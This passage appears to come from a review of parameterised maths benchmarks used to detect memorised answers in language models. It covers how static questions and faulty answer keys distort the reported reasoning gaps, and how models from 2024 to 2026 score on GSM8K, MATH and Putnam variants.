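Srivastava and colleagues kept the static questions in their calculation. For these questions, the "new" version in each snapshot was the original again, so a model that had solved the original passed the question. GPT-4 passed 541 questions, of which 239 were static and only 302 had versions that differed.

The reasoning gap is the percentage fall from accuracy on the originals to accuracy on the parameterised questions. For GPT-4 it depends a good deal on what happens to the 239:

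| Treatment of the 239 questions | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes, as published | 1 − 541/1,299 | 58.35% |
| Leave them out | 1 − 302/1,060 | 71.5% |
| Assume GPT-4 recalled them all, and count them as failures | 1 − 302/1,299 | 76.8% |

The 71.5% is the most useful of the three figures because it includes only questions on which GPT-4 could have failed a variant. The published 58.35% is correct for all 1,299 questions only if GPT-4 would have passed a fair variant of every static question, had one existed. That is very unlikely unless the static questions were much easier, because GPT-4 passed only 28.5% of the convertible ones.

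The same correction works for any model. Let *S* be the number of originals it solved, *U* the number of those without variants, and *F* the number with variants on which it failed at least one version. The published gap is *g* = *F*/*S*. If *u* = *U*/*S* is the share of solved questions without variants, then:

- The gap on convertible questions alone is *F*/(*S* − *U*), which equals *g*/(1 − *u*).
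- If the model would have failed *k* of the static questions, the gap on everything it solved is (*F* + *k*)/*S*. Since *k* can be anything from 0 to *U*, this gap lies between *g* and *g* + *u*.

For GPT-4, *F* is 758 and *u* is 18.4%, which gives the figures in the table. The bounds account only for the missing variants, not for new versions that are harder than the originals or contain mistakes.

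The published gap also has a ceiling. If a model fails every question that has variants, *F* is *S* − *U* and the gap is 1 − *u*, which is 81.6% at GPT-4's share of static questions. Srivastava and colleagues describe a gap of 100 as full memorisation, but no model that solves any static questions can reach 100. The largest gap they found was 80.31%. If static questions made up the same share of that model's correct answers as of GPT-4's, it failed about 98% of the questions it could fail.

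Static questions also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail the new versions of half the convertible questions they solved, but static questions make up 10% of one model's correct original answers and 30% of the other's. Their published gaps would be 45% and 35%, even though they did equally well on the new versions.

### Fixed questions in the AMC and AIME sets

Yao and colleagues state that they left three of the 40 AMC questions and six of the 30 from the 2024 AIME unchanged, because these depend on special constants or on a fixed geometrical figure. The reported scores show that these questions stayed in the parameterised sets. Three large models that made a single attempt at the AMC set scored 87.5%, 95.0% and 97.5%, which are 35, 38 and 39 out of 40 and are not possible with 37 questions. The AIME scores of 70.0%, 73.3% and 86.7% likewise fit 30 questions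 and not 24. The unchanged questions were not automatically marked wrong either, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on the AMC set.

The effect is modest for a strong model. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 27 of the 30 original AIME questions and 22 in the parameterised set, a fall of 18.5%. It missed only three originals, so it solved at least three of the six fixed questions. If it did equally well on the fixed questions in both sets, its score on the converted questions fell by between 20.8% and 23.8%.

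A weak model's whole score could come from the fixed questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 2.5% on the parameterised AMC set, which contains three fixed questions, and 3.3% on the AIME set, which contains six. Each score is equivalent to one correct answer, so the model may have failed every question that Yao and colleagues changed.

Gulati and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing their 100 variations with the 100 corresponding originals, leaving out the other 422 problems.

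### Why facts and reading are different

Srivastava and colleagues considered school and competition mathematics easy to convert, along with programming benchmarks such as HumanEval. They ruled out benchmarks of common sense, world knowledge and reading comprehension because these test understanding of English. They thought it possible to convert parts of mixed collections such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

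A factual question is unsuitable because there is nothing to derive. Understanding English isn't really the obstacle, since school word problems require it too. A program could turn *What is the capital of Australia?* into *What is the capital of Kenya?* and look up the answer in a table. But someone who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra need not know that Kenya's is Nairobi. Failing the second question would not make the first answer suspect, because such questions are meant to test memory.

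Some reading questions could be converted. For example, an invented passage might state that a museum opened in 1921 and moved to a new building in 1954, and the question might be how long it stayed in the first one. A program can change both years and subtract them to get the new answer. DROP, one of the reading benchmarks that Srivastava and colleagues ruled out, has many questions of this kind, but its passages describe real events. If the new dates contradict what a model learned in training, a wrong answer may mean only that the model relied on its training rather than the passage.

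### Changing the answer options

A multiple-choice question can be varied without changing its wording, by replacing the answer options. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) did this in *VarBench* because they found it hard to identify variables in the wording of such questions. They used the method on the harder part of ARC (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions).

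One ARC question asks which technology was developed most recently, with the options cellular telephone, television, refrigerator and airplane. A language model generated ten other correct options, including smartphone and 3D printer, and ten other wrong ones, including steam engine and typewriter. Choosing one correct option and three wrong ones gives 1,200 versions of the question. A model that had memorised only the answer "cellular telephone" would not find it among the new options.

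But the new options test other facts and can make the question easier or harder. Most people know that the smartphone came after the steam engine, even if they don't know when the cellular telephone was invented. The marked answer can also be wrong. The list of correct options includes the electric car, which dates from the 19th century, while the list of wrong options includes the vacuum cleaner, whose powered form came later. People had checked the lists, but without a rule for computing the answer, each combination depends on someone's knowledge. For this question, the program could compute the answer by picking the latest date from a table.

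Qian and colleagues tested 13 small open models on the three benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points on ARC and by 2.5 to 6.5 on CommonsenseQA. On TruthfulQA the change ranged from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 0.7. When the researchers changed the numbers in GSM8K, the same models lost 19.0 to 39.1 points.

Qian and colleagues suggest that the other three benchmarks may be less contaminated than GSM8K, or that models may cope better with changes to text than to numbers. The two kinds of change also differ in how much harder they make a question. In one GSM8K question, a girl gets $5 each day and buys four lollipops at 25 cents each, and the solver works out her savings over five days. The new version has $68 a day, five lollipops at 52 cents and 76 days, so the answer changes from $20 to $4,970.40. The larger fall on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that it was more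 contaminated than the other three.

### Rewording exam questions

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, changed the wording of 100 MMLU questions from six subjects but kept the answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite each question twice, once as a paraphrase and once with the important people or things described indirectly instead of named. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

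These are renamings, so a model may still give a memorised answer. The indirect version can also be harder for a model that has memorised nothing. If a history question replaces *Thomas Jefferson* with *the president who bought Louisiana*, for example, the model has to identify Jefferson before answering. The paraphrases do not add this step, but GPT-4o wrote them, and its own score rose by 8.9 points on them, possibly because it phrased the questions in a way that suited it. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the originals right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That is so low for a reasoning model that the test may have recorded its answers incorrectly.

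Reddy and Karmakar mainly emphasise the differences between subjects. With indirect wording, accuracy fell by 19.8 points in law and in ethics, but by only 2.1 in history. They link these differences to contamination, because a web search had found many questions from related subjects online. The link is weak, because the search found the largest share of questions online in science and mathematics, yet accuracy fell by only 8.3 points in biology and 5.1 in mathematics.

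The subject figures also contradict the overall result. Scores on the original questions average 66.0% across subjects but 61.5% across models. These averages should agree, because they come from the same answers and each subject has about the same number of questions. The discrepancy makes the average fall about 11.5 points by subject but 7.0 by model. Each subject has only about 17 questions, so one badly reworded question could move that subject's score by up to six points.

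### Procedures outside mathematics

Questions outside mathematics are easier to parameterise when experts in the subject follow explicit rules. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tests whether models can apply the documented methods of well-known investors. The paper describes Warren Buffett's method as six checks in a fixed order. The first is whether he understands the business, and a company that fails it, as pharmaceutical companies do, is rejected without further analysis. A program could change the company and its finances, then work through the checks to find the right verdict.

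Chen and Qu propose changing a question's scenario, financial measure or date. The date matters because an investor's position can change. Buffett called airlines a terrible business, then bought $7.7 billion of airline shares in 2016 and sold them at a loss in 2020. A question about his view of airlines therefore has a definite answer only if it specifies a date. Chen and Qu give one worked example but have postponed comparing the original questions with the changed versions, so it is not yet known whether the design can detect memorised answers.

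## Automatic conversion and faulty variants

Converting questions by hand is slow and error-prone. A language model can write the programs much faster, but it also makes mistakes, and a wrong answer key means that correct solutions are marked wrong. The value of a parameterised benchmark therefore depends heavily on how its makers check the programs.

*Executable Functional Abstractions* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) presents EFAGen, a system that converts competition questions automatically. A language model reads a question with its worked solution and writes a Python program with the same three kinds of function that Srivastava and colleagues wrote by hand, plus a fourth that stores the original values. The model writes many candidate programs for each question, for example 50, and five automatic tests remove the faulty ones.

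### What the five tests rule out

The baker question illustrates what each test does. The baker fills 14 trays with 6 rolls each and burns 5, so the right answer is 79.

1. The program must contain every required part. This removes unfinished programs, such as one that cannot compute an answer.
2. It must run without errors. This removes code that crashes.
3. The values must differ from one draw to the next. A program that always draws 14, 6 and 5 fails, because it can never produce a new question.
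4. The same values must always give the same answer. A program that uses a random number while computing the answer fails.
5. With the original values, the program must reproduce the original question and answer. A program that added the burnt rolls would get 89 and fail.

EFAGen draws 20 sets of values from each program to check that the draws differ and the answers are consistent.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, initially produced a passing program for only about 35% of precalculus questions, and did about 17% worse on Level 5 of MATH, the hardest level, than on Level 1. Khan and colleagues then had the model generate several programs for each of the 7,500 questions in the MATH training set, fine-tuned it on those that passed, and repeated the process for five rounds. Between the first round and the fifth, the pass rate rose from 52.93% to 81.38% in intermediate algebra, from 65.71%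 to 85.71% in geometry and from 65.95% to 78.73% at Level 5.

A program can pass all five tests and still have a wrong answer key. The model is trained to imitate programs that pass, including these faulty ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from programs passing the tests more often without being correct more often.

### Wrong answer keys that pass every test

Khan and colleagues print five programs that passed every test, and four of them have faulty answer keys. They chose these programs as illustrations, so four out of five is not an estimate of the overall error rate. Many of the other programs must be usable, since solved variants helped a model with the original questions.

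One of the faulty programs comes from a number theory question. In the original, dividing 4*x* by 20 leaves a remainder of 8, and dividing 3*x* by 20 leaves a remainder of 16. The question asks for the remainder when *x*² is divided by 20. Only numbers of the form 12 + 20*k* meet both conditions, so the answer is always 4. The program draws new coefficients, a new remainder and a new divisor, but its solver still computes *x* as 12 + 20*k*, with *k* fixed at 2, so *x* is always 52. It then returns the remainder when 52², or 2,704, is divided by the new divisor, so the other new numbers don't affect the answer.

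The question text has a separate fault, because it uses one number for both the second coefficient and the second remainder. In one possible version, 7*x* leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 40, and 3*x* leaves a remainder of 3. The correct remainder for *x* is then 1, but the program gives 24. With the original values, the text would give the remainder for 3*x* as 3 instead of 16, and no number would meet both conditions. The program therefore cannot reproduce the original question, although the last test is supposed to require this. The test may have compared only the answers.

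For 16 of the 91 divisors the program can draw, the program's key is 4, the same as the original answer. A model that had only memorised "4" would be marked correct on those versions.

The probability program is wrong for a different reason. The original question picks a random point in a rectangle 3 wide and 2 high, and asks for the chance that *x* is less than *y*. The qualifying points form a triangle of area 2, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. The program changes the rectangle but keeps the triangle's area at 2. For a rectangle 2 wide and 4 high, it returns 2/8 = 0.25. The right answer is 0.75, because *x* is less than *y* everywhere except in a triangle of area 2, which leaves 6 of the 8 units. For a rectangle 1.2 wide and 1.5 high, the program returns a probability of about 1.11, which is impossible.

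The faults in the other two programs are simpler:

- An algebra program divides one number in scientific notation by another, such as 9 × 10⁸ by 3 × 10³, and drops everything after the decimal point. It draws both numbers in the same way, so the first is smaller than the second half the time, and the key is then 0.
- A precalculus program is based on a question that gives a matrix and asks for two constants, both equal to 1/6. The program leaves the matrix alone and draws the constants at random from between 0 and 1/6, so its key is wrong every time.

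The fifth program, about the volume of a cylinder, has a correct key.

### Why the tests miss these faults

EFAGen compares the program's answer with a known correct answer only once, for the original values. A program that hard-codes a number from the worked solution, such as the 12 or the triangle's area, will always pass that comparison. The consistency test does not catch this error, because a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer each time. The variation test checks only the input values, not whether the answer depends on them.

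Another test would be to change one value at a time and check whether the answer changes. This would flag the number theory program, whose answer stays the same when the coefficient changes, but not the probability program, whose answer changes with the rectangle. It would also flag some correct programs, because their answers do not depend on every value.

A better test would compute the answer to new versions by a second method. For the number theory question, a short program could try every *x* from 0 to the divisor and keep those that meet both conditions. For the probability question, another could pick 100,000 random points in the rectangle and count how many have *x* less than *y*. Either program would expose the wrong answer key within a few new versions of its question.

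*AutoCode* (2025) describes a check of this kind for programming contests. A language model alters an existing problem and writes two solutions, an efficient one and a slow brute-force one. Checking the first against the second raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. The check can miss errors if the model misreads the problem the same way in both solutions.

Another option is to have a model solve the new question. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides one of the numbers in a question and asks for it. The baker's question could become *A baker fills some trays with 6 rolls each, burns 5 rolls and has 79 left; how many trays were there?* The answer, 14, is known in advance. A language model tries to solve the question, but can also flag it as having several answers or revealing the hidden number. The system keeps the question only if the model's answer matches the hidden number.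 This check catches many faulty questions but also discards sound ones that are too hard for the checking model, so the remaining questions may be easier than the originals.

### A hand-written template that would also pass

People also make mistakes that these tests would miss. In the spinner program by Srivastava and colleagues, the text still gives four sections when the code has added more labels. The program would pass all five of EFAGen's tests, because it runs without errors, draws different values, gives consistent answers and returns 7/20 for the original spinners.

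The program could, for example, label the first spinner 3, 8, 41207, 6, 5 and 2, and the second 1, 5, 7, 3 and 9. The third label on the first spinner can be any natural number up to about 100,000, however small the others are. The task is still to find the probability that the product is a two-digit even number. The answer key, based on all six labels, is 11/30. A solver who follows the word "four" and uses only the first four labels gets 8/20, or 2/5.

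A second program given the two lists of labels would also compute 11/30 and would not detect the fault, because the fault is in the question's wording. The check therefore has to start from the question text given to the model.

Khan and colleagues include a similar mistake in their instructions to the model. One of their three worked examples is about an acute triangle, in which every angle must be below 90°. The code draws two angles from 30° to 75°. To keep the third angle acute, it adjusts them if they add up to 150° or more, but the third angle is acute only if they add up to more than 90°. About 23% of draws fail this condition. For example, 35° and 40° leave 105° for the third angle.

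### Repeated checks by the same model

For PutnamGAP, Hao and colleagues relied mainly on their five o3 judges. They calculate that a faulty version has less than one chance in ten billion of passing two rounds in a row, assuming that a single judge accepts a faulty version 4% of the time. The probability that all ten judgements in two rounds are wrong is then 0.04¹⁰, which they multiply by 14 because a version has up to 14 chances to pass two rounds in a row.

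The 4% comes from 25 versions that the judges rejected, one of them mistakenly. These rejections can show how often the judges reject sound versions, but the calculation depends on how often they accept faulty ones. Measuring that would require a set of versions with known faults.

The calculation also treats the ten judgements as independent. All ten come from o3, which also wrote the version, so a misunderstanding that led it to write a wrong solution could easily lead it to approve that solution. If the same misunderstanding affected all ten judgements, the chance of accepting a faulty version would be close to 4% rather than one in ten billion.

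The human check gives a more realistic limit on the error rate. Hao and colleagues report that a spot-check of 10% of the 1,051 rewritten problems found no substantive errors, though elsewhere they describe the check as covering 15%. If people checked 10%, or about 105 problems, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.8% at the 95% confidence level. If they checked 15%, it could be as high as 1.9%. Either rate would be good for problems this hard, but both are far higher than the calculated rate.

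### Measured error rates

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, compared their method of rewriting questions with three earlier ones. VarBench, by Qian and colleagues, uses templates and programs that compute the answers. In Auto-Dataset and ITD, a language model rewrites the question without a template.

| Method | Correct keys, GSM8K | Correct keys, MATH | MATH questions rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
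| Auto-Dataset | 87.10% | 79.99% | 100% |
| ITD | 89.11% | 81.15% | 100% |
| VarBench | 95.14% | 87.36% | 58.76% |
| RePro | 100% | 100% | 59.16% |

Templates with programs produced the fewest wrong answer keys of the three earlier methods, but about one key in eight was still wrong on MATH. These figures come from Zhou and colleagues' implementation of VarBench, so the variants that Qian and colleagues published may be better or worse. Keys were wrong more often on harder questions. For Auto-Dataset and ITD, the share of correct keys fell from around 90% at Levels 1 and 2 to between 75% and 80% at Levels 4 and 5.

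RePro reaches 100% by keeping only questions whose answers have a formal proof. A language model rewrites the question, and a second model translates it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A third model looks for a proof, which Lean accepts or rejects. The system keeps the question only if the answer in the proof is the quantity the question asks for. This process would reject the number theory program's key of 24 if the translation was faithful, because no valid proof of it exists.

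The translation is the weak point, because Lean can check a proof but not whether the formal statement means the same as the English question. A language model compares the two three times, and all three comparisons must agree. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this filter is cautious but does not guarantee a match. The 100% figure is partly true by definition, because they score RePro with much the same checks that decide which of its questions to keep. The best independent support is a human audit of 2,400 questions from all four methods, which fully matched the automatic results.

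Proof checking reduces coverage. RePro kept a version of 88.31% of the GSM8K questions but only 59.16% of the MATH questions, and it kept versions of so few AIME questions that Zhou and colleagues left them out. In many of the failures, the prover did not find a proof. Allowing three attempts instead of one raised the MATH figure from 50.17% to 59.16%, and a stronger prover would probably raise it further. For now, the method favours questions that are easy to prove.

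Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, had much better results on hard questions without formal proofs. They used GPT-5 to write the programs and allowed up to 20 attempts at each question, with feedback after every failure. They obtained passing programs for all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, all 60 questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and 89 of 100 from a harder set, Beyond-AIME. The programs cost about $100 in total for GSM8K and about $11 per question for the AIME.

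Six auditors with PhDs in scientific and technical subjects solved the new AIME and Beyond-AIME questions without seeing the code. They accepted all 209 versions, which puts the error rate for further versions below 1.4% with 95% confidence, or below 2.0% if each program counts only once. The auditors saw at most two versions from each program, so a program could still fail on values it rarely draws. The GSM8K versions had no such audit.

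Cheng and colleagues used tests similar to EFAGen's, including the comparison with the original answer, and had a language model check each new question for contradictions. Like EFAGen's, their automatic checks did not recompute the answers to the new versions by a second method. Much of the difference in quality is therefore probably due to GPT-5, which is far stronger than Llama 3.1 8B and less likely to write a key that works only for the original values.

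The original answer matters too. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-5 make questions harder by changing their structure, so the original answers no longer applied. Auditors accepted only 1,733 of these 2,299 questions (75.4%) at first, and repairs brought the total to 2,187 (95.1%). The auditors found three kinds of mistake that running the code does not reveal: answer keys that mishandled limits on whole numbers or fractions, ambiguous wording, and values that made the question trivial.

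Human audits are reliable but slow. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had experts re-solve questions that language models had written from textbooks, which took about 24 minutes per question. In random samples, 3 of 202 answer keys were wrong. The experts also checked 88 questions that a leading model had missed, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong, and found 2 wrong keys. Islam and colleagues cite earlier audits that found a 5% error rate in GSM8K itself, so the 4.86% that Zhou and colleagues found in VarBench's versions of GSM8K is not unusually high.

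### How wrong keys affect the reasoning gap

Wrong keys make a model appear to have memorised more than it has. Suppose a model solves every question correctly, all the original keys are right and 12.64% of the new ones are wrong, the rate for VarBench on MATH. The model's average accuracy falls from 100% to 87.4%. If it must solve three new versions to get credit for a question, the result depends on how the wrong keys are distributed. If the same programs always produce them, the model passes 87.4% of the questions. If each version has a separate 12.64% chance of a wrong key, it passes 0.8736³, or 66.7%. The reasoning gap is then between 12.6% and 33.3%, even though the model has made no mistakes.

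Searching for difficult variants makes the problem worse, because it selects variants whose keys are wrong. Khan and colleagues took 20 of the easiest and 20 of the hardest MATH questions that GPT-4o could solve, and drew 50 variants of each. They counted a question as having a harder variant if GPT-4o got any of the 50 wrong. The algebra program whose key is 0 half the time would almost certainly meet that standard, even if GPT-4o divided every pair of numbers correctly.

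## How released models score on originals and on variants

The published comparisons run from early 2024 to 2026. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the older scores don't show what current models can do. The studies also score variants differently. Srivastava and colleagues require a correct answer to every version of a question, while the others average over versions or test only one. A gap of 58% in the first study and 16% in a later one therefore doesn't show that models improved.

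### MATH in early 2024

Srivastava and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B, on the originals and three snapshots. GPT-4 had the smallest reasoning gap, 58.35%, with accuracy falling from 25.98% on the originals to 10.82%. The largest gap was 80.31%. Excluding the questions that have no variants raises GPT-4's gap to 71.5%.

The open models solved only 1.86% to 12.28% of the originals, so they had little accuracy to lose. The range fell to between 0.52% and 4.34% when the variants counted too. Only 19 questions were passed by at least half of the open models. Fourteen were simple calculations, and the other five needed a basic property of an operation.

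A score that requires four right answers will fall somewhat even if a model has memorised nothing, because occasional mistakes add up. If a model had an 80% chance of solving any version of any question, its gap would be 20% with one snapshot, 36% with two and 49% with three. Srivastava and colleagues instead found that the gap was already close to its final value with one snapshot and hardly rose after the second. Occasional mistakes therefore explain little of the gap, and the models must mostly have failed the same questions each time. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, but so would a program that always generates a harder question or a wrong answer key.

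The gap grew with the difficulty level of the questions, for GPT-4 and for all the models together. Srivastava and colleagues take this to mean that models rely more on memorisation to solve harder questions. Their results by subject fit this explanation less well. The gap was smallest in prealgebra, precalculus and intermediate algebra. They call these the easiest subjects, but the last two are advanced by school standards. The gap may be smaller in these subjects because more of their questions are already in symbolic form, and such questions count as passes.

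The main reservation about these figures is how the models were prompted. They saw a few worked examples and had one attempt at each question, with no instruction to reason step by step. Gulati and colleagues cite a 2024 method that had several copies of GPT-4 work together and reached 87.92% on MATH, much higher than the 26% here. Claude 2.1 and the Mistral models tended to write out their steps anyway, and the marking software handled this badly. Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompts to reduce the gaps but left testing this for later. Their 58% figure for GPT-4 therefore applies to a kind of prompting that few people would now choose for a mathematics test.

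### School problems in late 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and put eight worked examples in every prompt. They tested 25 models on the 100 original GSM8K questions and on 50 snapshots of the templates, then averaged the scores over the snapshots. The table gives results for seven of the models, including their scores under the two structural changes described earlier: adding two conditions (such as a third price and a discount in the phone question) and adding an irrelevant remark.

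| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

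With new names and numbers, o1-mini did better and GPT-4o did practically the same, although Mirzadeh and colleagues write that all models did worse. Some of their other figures look like copying errors, because five base models have exactly the same averages and standard deviations on these variants as the versions of them trained to follow instructions. If those figures were right, the base version of Llama 3 8B would have gained 13.6 points on the variants and that of Gemma 7B would have lost 24.4. Of the 15 models outside these pairs, 14 did worse on the variants, and the median change was a fall of 5.3 points.

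Scores also varied between snapshots. Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best snapshot than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues find this striking because the questions in every snapshot take the same steps to solve. Critics have disputed the statistics, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

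Average scores stayed close to the original scores when only the names changed. They fell further when the numbers changed, and furthest when both did. A model that had memorised the answers would show this pattern, but so would one that found the new arithmetic slightly harder.

From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduce steps from their training data. Changing the numbers in the questions produced very little evidence of this in the strongest models they tested. They also argue that accuracy falls faster than the number of steps grows, but o1-preview did slightly better with two extra conditions than with none. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-analyses the results and finds that different models fail for different reasons.

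### Irrelevant remarks, then and now

The irrelevant remarks lowered scores the most, by 15 points even for o1-preview. In one question, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19, all at current prices. The irrelevant remark is that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but the model used last year's prices and answered $261.90.

Other questions are less clear. In one, a customer buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60, because giving food away does not change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated food and answered $39. That is wrong on a strict reading, but a solver could easily take the "if" to mean that the donation affects the answer.

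A re-test in March 2026 examined how much this kind of ambiguity matters. It covered GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and used 1,000 of the published questions with new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks, 945 of which were usable. With all 945, the models' scores fell about as much as in the 2024 paper. However, GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the remarks irrelevant. On the questions with those remarks, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

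This is good evidence that clearly irrelevant remarks no longer mislead such models much. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity alone caused the original drops, because the filter was so strict. For example, it removed a remark that the same bags held 8 kg last season, which a careful reader would ignore, just as they should ignore Liam's old prices. A second language model kept about 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero. But both filters were language models, so they may have removed the very remarks that mislead language models.

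The re-test measured only the effect of the remarks. Its baseline was the score on questions with new names and numbers, not on the GSM8K originals, so it doesn't show whether changing the numbers still lowers these models' scores.

### Putnam problems with a final answer

Strong models solve nearly all of the original school problems, so their scores have little room to fall. Putnam problems are hard enough to avoid this. Gulati and colleagues report that o1-preview solved 219 of the full set of 522 problems (41.9%), compared with 19.35% for GPT-4o.

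The 41.9% is the wrong baseline for the variants because only 100 problems have them, and o1-preview scored higher on the original versions of those problems than on the rest. It solved 51% of the 100 in their original form and 43% in the new versions, a fall of 8 points, or 15.7% of its original score.

These figures come from the paper's table of scores, which lists both scores for every model. The abstract gives a much larger fall for o1-preview, 19.6 points or 46.8%, which would put its score on the variants at about 22%, half the score in the table. The main text gives falls of 17% for o1-preview, 36% for GPT-4o and 37.5% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In the table, GPT-4o falls from 30% to 22% and the Qwen model from 33% to 24%, which is about 27% for each. Dividing these two falls by the lower score instead of the original one gives the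 main text's larger percentages.

Of the 21 models in the table, 18 did worse on the variants, two did equally well and one, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 6% to 7%. The drops varied a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell one percentage point (28% to 27%), while a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell 12 (19% to 7%).

Gulati and colleagues ran each model on five different snapshots of the variants and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the five scores. For o1-preview, GPT-4o and the Qwen model, the intervals for originals and variants do not overlap, so their lower scores on the variants are unlikely to come from one unlucky draw of numbers. But all five snapshots use the same 100 problems, so the intervals do not measure how much the result would vary with a different set of problems.

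The scores also combine the 37 variations that change constants with the 63 that keep the original answer. If renaming did not lower o1-preview's score, its whole loss came from the 37 and would be about 22 points on those problems. If renaming did lower the score, part of the loss occurred on problems where a memorised answer would still have been right.

### Putnam problems with new names or new numbers

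Hao and colleagues tested the two kinds of change separately. They ran 18 models on all 1,051 of their Putnam problems, with one attempt at each version. The table shows six of these models, and its last column gives the drop in score on the versions with new numbers as a percentage of the original score.

| Model | Originals | Garbled names | New numbers | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 63.5% | 19% |
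| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% | 24% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | 40.4% | 29.1% | 30% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.2% | 23.4% | 12.8% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% | 48% |

Renaming lowered most models' scores by a few points. With garbled names, o3 lost 4.7 points, its largest loss from any of the four kinds of renaming, but it gained 1.3 with descriptive names. With new numbers, it lost 12.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 14.9. Across all 18 models, the median loss calculated from each model's scores was about 3 points with garbled names and about 12 with new numbers, though the main text gives 10.3 for new numbers.

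Hao and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two kinds of change does not close as models get stronger. This is true in percentage points, but a model that solves 6% of the originals can lose at most 6 points. Stronger models lost a smaller share of their original scores. The three that solved more than half of the originals lost between 19% and 25% of their score on the versions with new numbers, while 12 of the other 15 lost more than 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, had the smallest relative loss.

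Of the problems it had solved in their original form, the median model failed 70% with new numbers and 40% with new names. The net loss with new names was only about 3 points, because models also solved renamed versions of problems they had failed in the original, and these gains offset most of the failures.

### Models from 2026

Hao and colleagues later tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, on a sample of 100 of the problems. They excluded any problem for which either version lacked a usable solution and grade, which left 76 pairs of an original and a version with new numbers. The model solved 56.6% of these originals and 32.9% of the new versions. This 23.7-point drop is larger than that of any of the 18 earlier models, but the sample is small. A rough 95% interval for the drop runs from 11 to 37 points, which includes Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop of 14.9 points.

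DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 43 of the 76 originals and 25 of the new versions. It failed the new version of 24 problems whose originals it had solved, and solved the new version of 6 whose originals it had failed. Its score fell by 42% in relative terms, but the loss is 56% if we count only the problems whose originals it had solved, which leaves out the 6 gains. The difference matters for studies that begin with solved problems, such as *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), which changes the numbers in school problems that the tested model, or another one, had already answered correctly. If the tested model starts with a perfect score, chance can only lower it.

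The exclusions may also have affected the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned a usable solution for 89 of the 100 originals but only 79 of the versions with new numbers. If the missing solutions were mostly to problems that were hard for the model, its true drop in score was larger than the published one.

Renaming cost DeepSeek-V4-Pro between 3.5 and 11.8 points. Only the largest loss, with garbled names, was statistically significant.

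One lucky or unlucky attempt could distort the result on a sample this small, so Hao and colleagues ran a related model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three times on the same problems. On the 87 problems with usable solutions in every run, its score fell by 26.4, 21.8 and 19.5 points when the numbers were changed. The scores varied by only a few points from run to run, so random variation in the model's answers cannot account for a loss of about 20 points.

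A mathematics agent from Intel, which can call a model repeatedly and run Python code, solved 11 of 40 originals, 8 of the versions with new numbers and 6 of the versions with garbled names. None of these differences is significant.

The strongest recent models' scores seem to fall less when only the presentation of a question changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changes the text of AIME problems in 13 ways but keeps the numbers the same. According to Hao and colleagues, it found that leading models were largely resilient to these changes. However, this result is weak evidence about contamination because the original answers remain correct.

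As of 2026, the newer models' scores on school arithmetic no longer fall much when a question includes a clearly irrelevant remark, but two recent models still lost about 20 points on Putnam problems with new numbers. Both of those models come from one developer, and stronger models may behave differently.

### Harder versions and lower scores

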